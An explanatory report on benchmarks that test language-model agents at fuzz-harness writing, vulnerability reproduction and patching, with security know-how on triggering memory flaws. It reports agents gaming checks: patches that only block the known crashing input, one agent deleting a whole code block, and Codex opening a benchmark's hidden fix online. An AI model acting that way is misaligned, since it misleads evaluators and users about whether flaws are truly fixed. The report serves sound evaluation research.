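# Evaluating language models at writing fuzz harnesses and finding software vulnerabilities

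## Fuzzing, harnesses and four security tasks for language models

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on very large numbers of generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour, usually a crash. It is one of the main ways developers find security vulnerabilities in programs written in C and C++, which do not stop a program from reading or writing memory it should not access. Since about 2023, companies and researchers have used large language models to write harnesses, the small programs that connect a fuzzing tool to the code under test, and to look for vulnerabilities by reading code and running experiments on it. It is hard to measure how well models do either job because of how fuzzing works and what counts as a right answer.

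### How fuzzing works

Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) defines fuzzing as running code on randomized inputs to cause the unexpected behaviour or crashes that signal bugs. But purely random inputs rarely reach much of the code. An image library, for example, rejects almost any random string of bytes at its first check because the string doesn't begin like an image file, so the code after that check goes untested.

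Coverage-guided fuzzers get around this by recording coverage, which is the parts of the code that each input runs. *libFuzzer*, the manual for the LLVM compiler project's widely used fuzzer, describes the loop. The fuzzer starts from a corpus, a collection of sample inputs, which for a graphics library might be a few small PNG, JPG and GIF files. It takes a sample, alters it at random (flips a bit, inserts a byte, splices in part of another sample) and runs the library on the result. If the altered input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and later alterations build on it. The loop continues until an input causes a failure, and the fuzzer then saves that input to disk so that a developer can replay it.

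A toy program in the same manual illustrates how much this feedback helps. The program crashes only when its input begins with three particular characters. A byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing would succeed about once in 16.8 million tries. But the program checks the characters one at a time, and each correct character makes it run new code. A coverage-guided fuzzer can therefore keep an input whose first character is correct and work on the second, which turns one search among millions into three much smaller ones.

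Most fuzzers measure coverage in edges. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that an edge is a transition from one block of code to the next, and that the fuzzer records which transitions have happened at least once. Developers also quote coverage as a percentage of a project's lines. Code can have high coverage by either measure and still contain bugs. In GitHub's example, a web-server function divides by zero whenever a field sent by the user has one particular value. A fuzzer ran the function, including the faulty line, 1,910 times without finding the bug because the field never had that value.

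A mistake does not always cause a crash. A C program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer (a reserved block of memory) will often keep running with whatever data it finds there, so developers usually combine fuzzing with a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program. The best known is AddressSanitizer. According to its manual, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, it detects accesses outside the bounds of a buffer, use of memory that the program has already released, and attempts to release the same memory twice, but makes the program run about half as fast. On the first error, the program stops and prints a report with the type of error, whether the program was reading or writing and how many bytes, the call stack (the chain of functions that led to the faulty line), and where the program had reserved and, if relevant, released the memory.

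The manual also states that AddressSanitizer does not produce false alarms. This is true in the narrow sense that any memory error it reports did occur. But the call stack shows where the error was detected, which can be far from the mistake that caused it, and the report does not establish whose code was at fault.

Much of the evidence on language models in this field draws on OSS-Fuzz, a service Google launched in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously and free of charge. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Google's *Architecture* page describes the process. A project's maintainer or an outside volunteer writes the harnesses and build instructions. OSS-Fuzz builds the project and fuzzes it on Google's machines. When it finds a bug, it files a report and notifies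 the project's owners, who repair the code. It then keeps checking whether the repair worked.

Each closed case leaves an input that triggers the flaw, a version of the code with the flaw and a version without it. These are close to ideal materials for testing a model. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,507 such cases from 188 projects into tasks for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and run in a loop.

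### What a harness has to do

A fuzzer can test a complete program directly, by feeding it files. A library is different. It is code for other programs to use, such as the code with which a photo viewer opens pictures, and it has no starting point of its own, only functions that expect particular kinds of arguments in a particular order. Somebody has to write the piece in between, and that piece is the harness, also known as a fuzz driver or fuzz target. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, describe it as a bridge that translates the fuzzer's inputs, prepares whatever state the library needs and clears up afterwards. (Papers on AI agents often use "harness" for something unrelated, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it. The unambiguous name for that is agent scaffold.)

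*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists four things a harness must do. It must turn the string of bytes it receives from the fuzzer into arguments of the right types, call the library's functions in a meaningful sequence, handle errors without crashing, and free any resources it has allocated before it returns.

Each part of a harness is easy to get wrong. If a function takes a set of options, a name and some data, the harness has to extract all three from one string of bytes. *Write a fuzzer*, from the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system, shows a standard helper that takes a number from the bytes, then a piece of text, and treats the rest as data. The right order of calls can be harder to work out, because many functions depend on undocumented setup. For example, an image decoder may need one call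 to open a file and another to read its dimensions before it can produce any pixels.

Most altered inputs are broken in some way, so the harness must cope with inputs that are empty, huge or malformed, and must never shut the process down, according to LLVM. When the library correctly refuses a damaged file, the harness has to stop there instead of asking for the pixels anyway. Releasing memory matters more than in an ordinary program because the fuzzer calls the same code millions of times in a session, and a small leak on each call soon uses up the machine's memory, as Chromium's *Efficient Fuzzing Guide* points out. The harness should also behave identically whenever it gets the same input. If it makes random choices, the fuzzer cannot determine whether new coverage came from the input. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* also recommends good starting inputs, good coverage of the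 code that the harness tests, and a short trial run to make sure that the harness does not crash at once.

Harnesses are scarce because writing one takes time and knowledge of the project. In August 2023, Google reported that OSS-Fuzz reached only around 30% of an average project's code, and that writing harnesses was one of the few steps it had not yet automated. Google then had a language model write harnesses for tinyxml2, a small library that reads XML files. These raised line coverage from 38% to 69%, which Google estimated would have taken a person at least a day of work.

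A shortage of harnesses can leave vulnerabilities undiscovered. After seven years in OSS-Fuzz, the multimedia framework GStreamer had two active harnesses and about 19% coverage, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses. In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, and more harnesses would very likely have caught some of them. But adding harnesses doesn't solve the problem completely. The PDF library Poppler had 16 harnesses and around 60% coverage, and GitHub's researchers still found a critical flaw in the document viewer built on it. The flaw was in another library, which the viewer shipped by default but the OSS-Fuzz build left out.

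### One flaw, four tasks

A small hypothetical library reads an invented image format. Each file starts with a 16-byte header, followed by blocks of data. Each block begins with a length field, which gives the number of bytes that follow. The library copies that many bytes without checking that the file has that many left. If the length field is 5,000 and only 20 bytes remain, the library also reads 4,980 bytes of memory that belong to something else. This common mistake is listed in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses as MITRE's *CWE-130*, "improper handling of length parameter inconsistency". Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that exposed private data from web servers in 2014, was of this type.

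A language model can work on this flaw at several stages. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) divides work on a vulnerability into discovering it, creating a proof of concept, and repairing it. A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input that triggers the vulnerability, usually causing a crash. Harness writing comes before these stages because the harness gives a fuzzer the chance to discover the vulnerability.

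In the harness task, the model receives the library's source code and a target, which may be a single function, a group of functions or a feature such as "decode an image". It returns the code of a harness. In Sheng and colleagues' formal definition, the model is given a codebase *L* with a set of callable functions *A*, and a target *τ*. It must produce a program *H* that accepts bytes, maps them to typed arguments and calls some subset of *A* in a sequence that exercises *τ*. The harness is valid if it satisfies a set of conditions *C*(*L*, *τ*). Nearly all the difficulty of evaluation comes from *C*, which differs from one method to the next. Most tools require that the harness compile, call its target, survive a short run and raise coverage.

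For the image library, a sensible harness would pass the fuzzer's bytes to the library as a complete file, read the header, decode the picture and release the memory. A fuzzer that starts from a few valid images would probably find a bad length field before long, because it works mostly by altering a few bytes of a valid file. Suppose instead that the harness passes on only the first 16 bytes of every input. It compiles, calls the decoder, runs without crashing and raises coverage a little, but it can never reach the flaw because those bytes contain only a header. Or suppose that the harness gives the library a buffer size larger than the real one. The sanitizer will then report an out-of-bounds read inside the library, much as it would for the real flaw, although the error is in the harness. This is called a harness-induced crash. When Sheng and colleagues approached the maintainers of 50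 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-written harnesses, the main concern they heard was about earlier automated tools that had produced many reports of such crashes.

In discovery, the model receives the source code, usually with the means to build and run it, but is not told whether the code has a flaw or where. It returns a report that locates and explains the problem, often with an input that demonstrates it. In CyberGym this is "Level 0", the setting without a description of the flaw. Shi and colleagues go further in their end-to-end setting, where they withhold the known PoC, the crash log and the fix, and ask the agent to find, trigger and repair a vulnerability.

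A good report on the image library would name the function that copies the blocks and point out the unchecked length. An evaluator who has that flaw on a list can mark it as found. If the model also reports an arithmetic error for extremely wide images, and that error is not on the list, it may be a mistake or a real flaw. Running the model's input with a sanitizer helps to decide which. Shi and colleagues accept a flaw other than the one on file because a project often has several. Whether to accept other flaws makes a large difference to the results. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents passed the accepted tests on 65.9% of 920 tasks, but the repair also stopped the benchmark's recorded crash in only 22.2%.

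Sanitizers also miss some flaws. A logic error that lets the wrong user open a file causes no memory error, so a test that only detects crashes will miss it. *MobileCybench* (Zhang et al., 2026) uses programs called probes to check whether a security property still holds. A probe can catch a flaw that nobody knew about when the probe was written, but only if the flaw violates a property the probe checks.

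Producing a PoC for a known flaw is a narrower job. The model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, for instance that an image library does not check a block's stated length against the remaining data. It returns an input that triggers the flaw, in this case an image file. To do this, it must still work out how to get the library to accept the file as an image and how to make it run the faulty code. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

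Checking the answer is comparatively simple because the fix exists. Wang and colleagues run the file on the versions before and after the fix, both with sanitizers, and accept it only if the old version crashes and the new one does not. Without the run on the fixed version, a file that crashed the library for an unrelated reason would pass. An oracle is the rule or program that decides whether an answer is right, and this paired test is the cleanest one in the field.

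CyberGym's main task gives the model a description of a flaw's type, approximate location and cause, so a score on it measures how well the model can demonstrate a flaw that somebody else has found, rather than discover one itself. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) nonetheless calls CyberGym a "vulnerability-finding benchmark" and reports that models went from finding under 20% of its vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. This is real and very fast progress at demonstrating flaws that have already been described.

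In the last task, patching, the model typically receives the vulnerable code, the sanitizer's report and a working PoC, and returns a change to the code. For a weakness like the one in the image library, *CWE-130*, in the copy of the catalogue entry kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), recommends finding and resolving any mismatch between the size field and the actual size of the data. In practice, the library should compare the two sizes and reject the file if they differ.

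A poor patch can pass the obvious test, which is to rebuild the library and run the PoC again. For example, a model could make the library reject every block that claims more than 4,000 bytes. The PoC, which claims 5,000, would no longer crash the library, but a file that claims 3,000 and contains 20 still would, and large valid pictures would no longer open. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The mistake was in the compiler, but the crash happened later, in the part that runs the compiled program. An agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the PoC from working but left similar operations exposed. The benchmark therefore also tests patches with other crashing inputs, the project's own unit tests, and harmless inputs on which the patched program must produce the same output as a correctly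 repaired one. Across 11 agents, relying on the single PoC had inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

| Task | The model receives | The model returns | How an evaluator can check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a harness | Library code and a target function or feature | Code that passes a fuzzer's bytes to the library | Compile it, run it briefly, see whether it calls the target and raises coverage | Whether it uses the library correctly and reaches the code that matters |
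| Discovering a vulnerability | Code, usually with the means to build and run it, and no hint of a flaw | A report, often with an input that demonstrates the flaw | Compare it with known flaws, run the input with a sanitizer, or ask an expert | How many other flaws the model missed |
| Producing a PoC | Code from before the fix and a description of the flaw | An input, such as an image file | Paired test: a crash before the fix and none after it | Little, if the fix is complete and changes nothing else |
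| Patching | Vulnerable code, a sanitizer report and a PoC | A change to the code | Rerun the PoC, then try other crashing inputs, harmless inputs and unit tests | Behaviour that none of the tests exercise |

### The missing answer key

When the task is to write a PoC or a patch, somebody has already found the flaw, and the evaluator has a repaired version of the program to compare against. The tests can be too lenient, as the patching results show, but an evaluator can see what is wrong with them and add better ones. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SEC-bench* around these two tasks and mentioned harness writing and vulnerability discovery only as harder tasks that others might add.

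A harness has no single correct form. Two good harnesses for the image library might share almost no code, with one passing in whole files and the other building images from separate options and pixels. Scoring harnesses by their similarity to a human-written reference would therefore penalise good work. Counting the bugs a harness helps to find is also unreliable, because the count depends partly on how long the fuzzer ran and whether the library had any bugs left.

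Discovery is hard to evaluate because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, agents that were supposed to reproduce old flaws also found 10 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. An evaluator can at least try to measure precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct, but this takes a great deal of expert time. Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of the over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities it had from six months of scanning. Recall, the share of all real flaws that the model found, can't be calculated without knowing the total. What evidence, then, would be enough to show that a model writes good harnesses, or that it finds most of the flaws in a program?

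## Benchmarks of PoC generation and patching on known flaws

Most published scores in this field are for producing a PoC and patching, the two tasks that have an answer key. The best scores on SEC-bench's patching tasks rose from 34% in 2025 to 97% in 2026, and those on CyberGym rose from 22% to about 86%. Researchers have since looked more closely at the answers behind such scores and found that some passing answers were wrong and that some graders had rejected correct ones.

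### How a public vulnerability becomes a task

Lee and colleagues built SEC-bench from public vulnerability reports, most of which were unusable. They began with 38,201 entries in OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Only 4,836 had enough documentation to work from, and only 898 of those included a sanitizer's report of the crash.

Three AI agents then worked on these 898 candidates in turn. The first rebuilt the old, vulnerable version of the program and succeeded for 81.7% of them. The second took a PoC from the bug report, or wrote one if the report had none, and succeeded on 39.4% of the programs that reached it. The third separated the fix from the unrelated edits that developers often make at the same time, and succeeded 69.2% of the time. That left 200 verified vulnerabilities in 29 projects, at an average cost of $0.87 per verification.

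A PoC counted as verified only if it triggered the sanitizer in the old version and not in the fixed one. Two of the researchers also reviewed the cases by hand. They deleted fixes that developers had pasted into bug reports, because an agent could have copied them. They also corrected 17 cases that failed an automatic recheck.

The benchmark includes a flaw only if an AI agent could reproduce it, so flaws that are hard to trigger tended to be excluded. Of 48 candidates from the PHP language, for example, two were kept. The tasks are also concentrated in a few projects, with five supplying 132 of the 200.

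In the PoC task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw with the sanitizer's report, and a script that builds and runs the program. (Lee and colleagues call this script a harness, but it is not a fuzz harness.) The agent passes if the input it writes makes the sanitizer report the right type of error in the expected place. In the patching task, the agent also receives a working PoC. It passes if its patch compiles and the PoC no longer triggers the sanitizer.

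The scores from 2025 are now out of date. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of three models in a preliminary comparison, produced a valid PoC for at most 18.0% of the 200 flaws and a passing patch for at most 34.0%. PoCs were harder because most needed specific bytes at specific positions, which the agent had to work out from the program's memory layout. The results were also noisy. When Lee and colleagues ran one agent five times, it averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so small gaps between agents meant little.

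### A near-perfect patching score

According to its website, SEC-bench added tasks from OSS-Fuzz in December 2025 and had 300 patching tasks by September 2026, when Shen and colleagues published PatchBench. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on these tasks with the GPT-5.6 Sol model and a limit of $5 per task. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks.

They doubt that this shows skill at repair. The developers' fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and the test checks only that one known input no longer causes a crash.

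To look for memorised fixes, they compared each agent's patch with the developer's. Plain text comparison works badly here, because a different error message or an added comment can make two equivalent patches look unrelated. Their measure, DiffBLEU, is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 *B* + 0.3 *B*ₖ + 0.2 *S* + 0.2 *D*

*B* measures how many short runs of code the two patches share, ignoring comments and treating added and removed lines separately. *B*ₖ does the same but gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. *S* compares the grammatical structure of the code around the two changes, and *D* compares how values flow through it. Shen and colleagues treat a patch that scores above 0.75 as probably memorised. This threshold produced no false positives in a sample they checked by hand.

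On average, 11% of the models' patches scored above the threshold when the models saw only the faulty function and the code around it. The share rose to 25% when the same models worked as agents with access to the whole project. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the fix.

An agent could also produce a patch similar to the original fix without having memorised it. Many fixes add a single check, which competent programmers might write in much the same way, and an agent that has read the whole project can follow its conventions. High similarity is therefore weaker evidence of memory than the label "memorised" implies. Comparing flaws from before and after a model's training cutoff would separate the two explanations better. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found no significant difference, but with only 15 flaws in each group they could have missed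 a large one.

The lenient test looks like the bigger problem. Codex changed a function on the crash's call stack in 81% of its patches. In 92 tasks the developers had fixed the flaw outside the functions on the call stack, yet 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks changed a function on the stack and still passed. Many of these patches probably blocked the crash without correcting the mistake that led to it, as in the mruby example.

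PatchBench tries to remove both problems. Shen and colleagues chose old flaws whose fix lies outside the call stack. They reintroduced each flaw into a newer version of its project, then renamed variables and rearranged the code so the original fix no longer fitted. They prepared a reference fix by hand for each of the 213 resulting tasks. They also fuzzed each program in two ten-minute sessions to collect more test inputs. The first session started from the PoC and stayed close to the PoC's path through the program. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing.

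Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoC on 97.2% of these tasks, nearly the same rate as on SEC-bench, but passed all the tests on only 59.2%. Patches that resembled the developers' fixes almost disappeared. An agent evidently doesn't need to remember a fix to score 97% on a test with a single PoC, so the high SEC-bench score is probably due to the test more than to memory, although the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

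The single-PoC test also ranked agents wrongly. GPT-5, running in the open-source agent scaffold OpenHands, stopped 96.2% of the PoCs and solved 42.3% of the tasks, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same scaffold stopped only 77.9% but solved 44.1%. Codex improved only from 59.2% to 61.5% with five times the spending budget.

Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a stricter test, 41 added a check near the crash that other inputs could get around. Some failures by other agents were cruder. Buttercup, for example, prevented a crash in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

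Even the stricter tests let some bad patches through. Shen and colleagues read the patches that had passed every test and found that 7.1% of those from Codex left part of the underlying mistake in place. They found no sign that the comparison of program outputs rejected good patches, since none of the 18 Codex patches that only this comparison had rejected fixed the flaw.

The form of the PoC an agent receives can also change its score. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) compared PoCs supplied as raw binary files with PoCs supplied as readable test code. Agents stopped markedly more of the readable PoCs, but their patches were no better. The paper recommends also running the test that the project's developers wrote for their fix, which takes less work than running a full set of regression tests and reflects the purpose of the fix.

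Benchmarks can also avoid public fixes by using newly created flaws. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) inserted new vulnerabilities into real projects to make 250 tasks, 150 of which they keep private. Their tests reject the known fix for the project's original vulnerability, so an agent that reproduces it from memory fails. They also withhold the flaw's description, PoC and location, because they think supplying these would reduce the task to repairing a known flaw. The agent therefore has to do some discovery before it can write a patch. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of the tasks on a single attempt.

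### Reusing the data for harnesses and discovery

Lee and colleagues mentioned two harder tasks, harness writing and vulnerability discovery, but did not work out how others could build them from SEC-bench's data. Much of the data would be reusable, but several parts of it would reveal the answers.

| Material in a SEC-bench task | For a harness-writing task | For a discovery task |
|---|---|---|
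| Vulnerable code, build script, list of dependencies | Give to the model | Give to the model |
| Command that runs the PoC | Withhold, because it shows how to reach the faulty code | Withhold, because it shows which program and options to examine |
| Description and sanitizer report | Withhold, because they name the function to target | Withhold, because they are the answer |
| PoC | Keep for grading, but only some harnesses could accept it | Keep for grading |
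| Fixed version of the code | Keep for grading | Keep for grading |

The build environment is the most useful part, since compiling an old version of a large program takes a lot of work and the environment doesn't reveal the flaw. An evaluator could also use the known flaw to check harnesses in a way that coverage cannot. They could fuzz the old version with the model's harness for a fixed time and see whether the fuzzer rediscovers the flaw. If an input that crashes the old version also crashes the fixed one, the harness itself may be at fault.

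Running the stored PoC through the new harness would be quicker but less fair, because the PoC is usually a file made for one particular program. A good harness that reads the file's bytes in a different order would not crash on it. A fuzzer may also miss the flaw in the time allowed even with an excellent harness, so failure on one task would be weak evidence that the harness is bad.

For tasks from OSS-Fuzz, the evaluator would also have to remove any harness already in the project and any traces of the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* points out that different ways of copying a project's source code expose different amounts of its history.

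No amount of hiding would make the answer key complete for discovery, since each task's key has a single entry.

### CyberGym and the paired test

OSS-Fuzz already held a PoC for each of CyberGym's flaws, but Wang and colleagues still needed to find the exact change that fixed each flaw. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds projects daily, so they searched one day's changes for the first one after which the PoC stopped working. GPT-4.1 then turned the developer's note on that change into a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. The agent gets this description, the code from before the fix, and a running copy of the program, so it can submit an input, see what happens, and try again.

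GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it. In 2025, the best result on the full set of 1,507 tasks was 17.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 with extended reasoning reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. Agents did best when a very short input was enough to trigger the flaw. They succeeded only around 10% of the time when the known PoC was longer than 100 bytes, as it was in about two thirds of the tasks.

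By June 2026 several models had scored above 80% on CyberGym. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) reports 85.3% for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. These scores are so close that the benchmark no longer separates the best models well. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five cybersecurity benchmarks but not CyberGym.

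All these scores depend on the paired test and on the inference that a crash stopped by the fix came from the flaw in the description. This inference holds only if the fix removed that flaw completely and removed nothing else.

The hypothetical image library shows how it can fail. Suppose the developers fix the unchecked block length and, in the same change, start rejecting images that are too wide. The description mentions only the block length, but an agent that submits an extremely wide image will pass despite finding the wrong flaw. Or suppose the library copies blocks in two places and the developers add the length check to only one. An input that reaches the other place demonstrates the described flaw, but the agent fails because the input crashes both versions.

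Ding and Wu measured how often CyberGym accepts inputs that trigger the wrong flaw. They reviewed the 1,286 inputs from GLM-5.3 that had passed the paired test and judged that 89 triggered something other than the intended flaw. They could not tell for another 10. Removing all 99 lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

Ding and Wu also checked the tasks, taking the flaw in the recorded crash report as the intended one. In 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%), they found materials that were inconsistent with one another. Passes on these tasks triggered the wrong flaw in 50 of 234 cases, or about one in five, compared with 39 of 1,052 on the other tasks. Triggering the wrong flaw is hardly the agent's fault if the description points to it. Ding and Wu say that their verdicts on individual inputs still need independent confirmation. Even if all the verdicts are right, a fall of 6.5 points is small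 compared with the rise since 2025.

Wang and colleagues found evidence of the opposite error. In their 2025 runs, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the version after the fix, all of which count as failures in the paired test. Some triggered unrelated flaws, but in 18 cases the developers' fix was incomplete and the agent had found a way around it. For those cases, Wang and colleagues replaced the "after" version with the first one that fully removed the flaw. This corrects only the incomplete fixes they know about, and stronger agents may well find others.

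Success at attacking software is only partly "self-certifying", the term Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use because a crash or a working exploit is its own proof. A score for reproducing known flaws depends on whether the agent found the flaw it was asked to find, and a crash proves only that the program misbehaved on that input.

### Browsers, kernels and a model as grader

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to SEC-bench from largely the same group. It criticises earlier benchmarks, including SEC-bench, on three main points.

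CyberGym supplies the harnesses, so the agent can concentrate on altering input bytes and does not have to work out how an outsider could reach the faulty function through the program's public features. Benchmarks also give agents too much information. SEC-bench supplies sanitizer reports and CyberGym supplies descriptions of the vulnerability, and either can name the vulnerable function, which a person looking for bugs would have to find. In addition, fixed grading rules cannot reliably recognise a correct PoC.

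SEC-bench Pro has 344 tasks from three very large programs: 103 from V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, 104 from SpiderMonkey, which does the same in Firefox, and 137 from the Linux kernel. The agent has 90 minutes to write a JavaScript or C program that triggers the flaw, and it may not use a fuzzer. The instructions name the source files to look at, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect, so the task falls somewhere between reproducing a described flaw and discovering an unknown one.

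Codex with GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks, 201 (58.4%). Its success rate was 77.4% on Linux but only 47.6% on V8 and 44.2% on SpiderMonkey. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how an input reaches the flaw. A C program can call the kernel's functions directly, while a JavaScript program has to steer the browser's compiler into a particular internal state. Claude Opus 4.6 solved far fewer tasks overall, mostly because it ran out of time. Among the runs it finished, it had the highest success rate on all three programs. The two might have ranked differently with a three-hour limit.

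Lee and colleagues grade each PoC by running it on three versions of the program: the vulnerable one, the patched one, and the latest one. A language model reads the task details and the output from all three, and decides whether the crash matches the intended flaw. They compared this judge with two fixed rules, one that accepts any crash of the vulnerable version and one that is a form of the paired test. To establish which verdicts were correct, they inspected by hand every PoC that the judge had accepted and every rejected one that had crashed the vulnerable version.

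| Agent and program | Any crash counts | Paired rule | Model as judge | Correct after manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, V8 | 58 | 18 | 49 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5, SpiderMonkey | 68 | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5, Linux | 116 | 52 | 102 | 106 |
| Opus 4.6, V8 | 42 | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| Opus 4.6, SpiderMonkey | 34 | 22 | 29 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6, Linux | 64 | 37 | 54 | 54 |

Counting any crash nearly doubles the score of Opus 4.6 on V8. The paired rule errs mostly by undercounting. Across all the agents, it rejected 204 of the 464 tasks that manual review confirmed as solved. In one Linux case (CVE-2023-31248), the agent triggered the right error, but the fixed kernel still crashed because of a closely related bug.

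However, 204 is not a fair estimate of CyberGym's own error rate. This comparison requires the fixed program to finish cleanly, while CyberGym requires only that the sanitizer report nothing. A program that correctly rejects a malicious input and exits with an ordinary error message would fail this comparison's rule but pass CyberGym's. Lee and colleagues list such harmless exits among the causes of the rejections, but do not say how many there were. Browsers and kernels also crash for unrelated reasons more readily than the small libraries that make up much of CyberGym.

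The model-based judge accepted 455 tasks as solved, of which 451 were correct, giving a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2% (451 of 464). All its mistakes were on Linux. A fixed rule that also used the third version of the program, accepting a crash if either of the two later versions ran cleanly, still let through 61 wrong answers because it could not check whether the crash was in the right place.

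These figures are very good, but the people who established the correct answers were reviewing the judge's verdicts, and reviewers tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. Having a second team grade the same PoCs without seeing the verdicts would be a better test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues are warier of such judges, citing research in which model judges agreed with one another but not with the results of running the code. They use models to help design their tests but have a program compute the score. The judge in SEC-bench Pro has better evidence than most, since it reads crash reports from real runs instead of estimating whether an answer looks right.

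Besides grading, internet access and administrator rights also inflated scores. In earlier runs, Codex with GPT-5.5 had internet access and solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. The logs show that in some cases it had found and opened the fix that the benchmark was hiding. Those runs also used administrator rights. When Lee and colleagues repeated 73 apparent successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, 49 did not work without those rights. They then reran everything offline with the proper permissions, and GPT-5.5 solved 106.

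Newer models have scored well above 58%. In June 2026 Machine Heart reported 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 63.1% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 score is about five points higher than the one Lee and colleagues measured. In September OpenAI published 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so different settings may explain part of the difference from the original study, but the gain is too large for them to explain most of it.

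The flaws in SEC-bench Pro are public too, and OpenAI acknowledges the concern that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have affected benchmark results. It therefore tested its models on flaws from June to August 2026. The task was exploit development, which goes a step further than a PoC by using a known flaw to take control of a program. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the older test, ExploitBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. On the recent flaws they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The recent flaws may be harder, since OpenAI did not match the two sets for difficulty. But Astra still outscored the older model on them, so better recall of published flaws is unlikely to explain all of its progress.

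## What coverage, bug counts, precision and recall can measure

Without an answer key, evaluators have to score harnesses and vulnerability discovery indirectly. They score harnesses mostly by coverage and the number of bugs found, and they score discovery by precision and recall. Researchers have studied coverage and bug counts for years as ways to compare fuzzers. Much of what they learned applies to harnesses, because the main way to find out what a harness can do is to run a fuzzer on it.

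### Why one fuzzing run is not enough

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every paper's experiments. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare a popular fuzzer, AFL, with a newer version called AFLFast on five programs. They generally ran each combination at least 30 times, for 24 hours each time.

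Fuzzers alter inputs at random, so two runs with the same settings can produce very different results. On nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, one AFL run produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run produced around 800. But the median over 30 runs was higher for AFLFast, at about 1,250 compared with 400 for AFL. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers and found that 17 did not give the number of runs, which they took to mean one.

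Run time and starting inputs also affected which fuzzer found more crashes. When both fuzzers started on nm from three sample files, AFLFast had a median of 4 crashes after 6 hours and AFL had 0, but after 24 hours AFL led 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant. When the fuzzers started from an empty file, AFLFast found 1,239 crashes and AFL found 448. With one valid file, they found almost the same number, 24 and 23.

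A comparison of two models' harnesses has all these sources of chance and one more, since a model may write a different harness each time. The comparison therefore needs several harnesses from each model and several runs of each harness. Giving every harness the same starting inputs may also be unfair. For example, sample image files suit a harness that passes whole files to the library, but are little help to one that builds an image from separate options and pixels.

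Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, recommend testing on at least 10 programs, with 10 to 20 runs of 12 to 24 hours on each. For 10 programs with one harness each, this takes 1,200 to 4,800 hours of processor time per model.

Published work often falls short of this. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They found that 55% used fewer than 10 runs in at least one experiment, 63% used no statistical test, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims.

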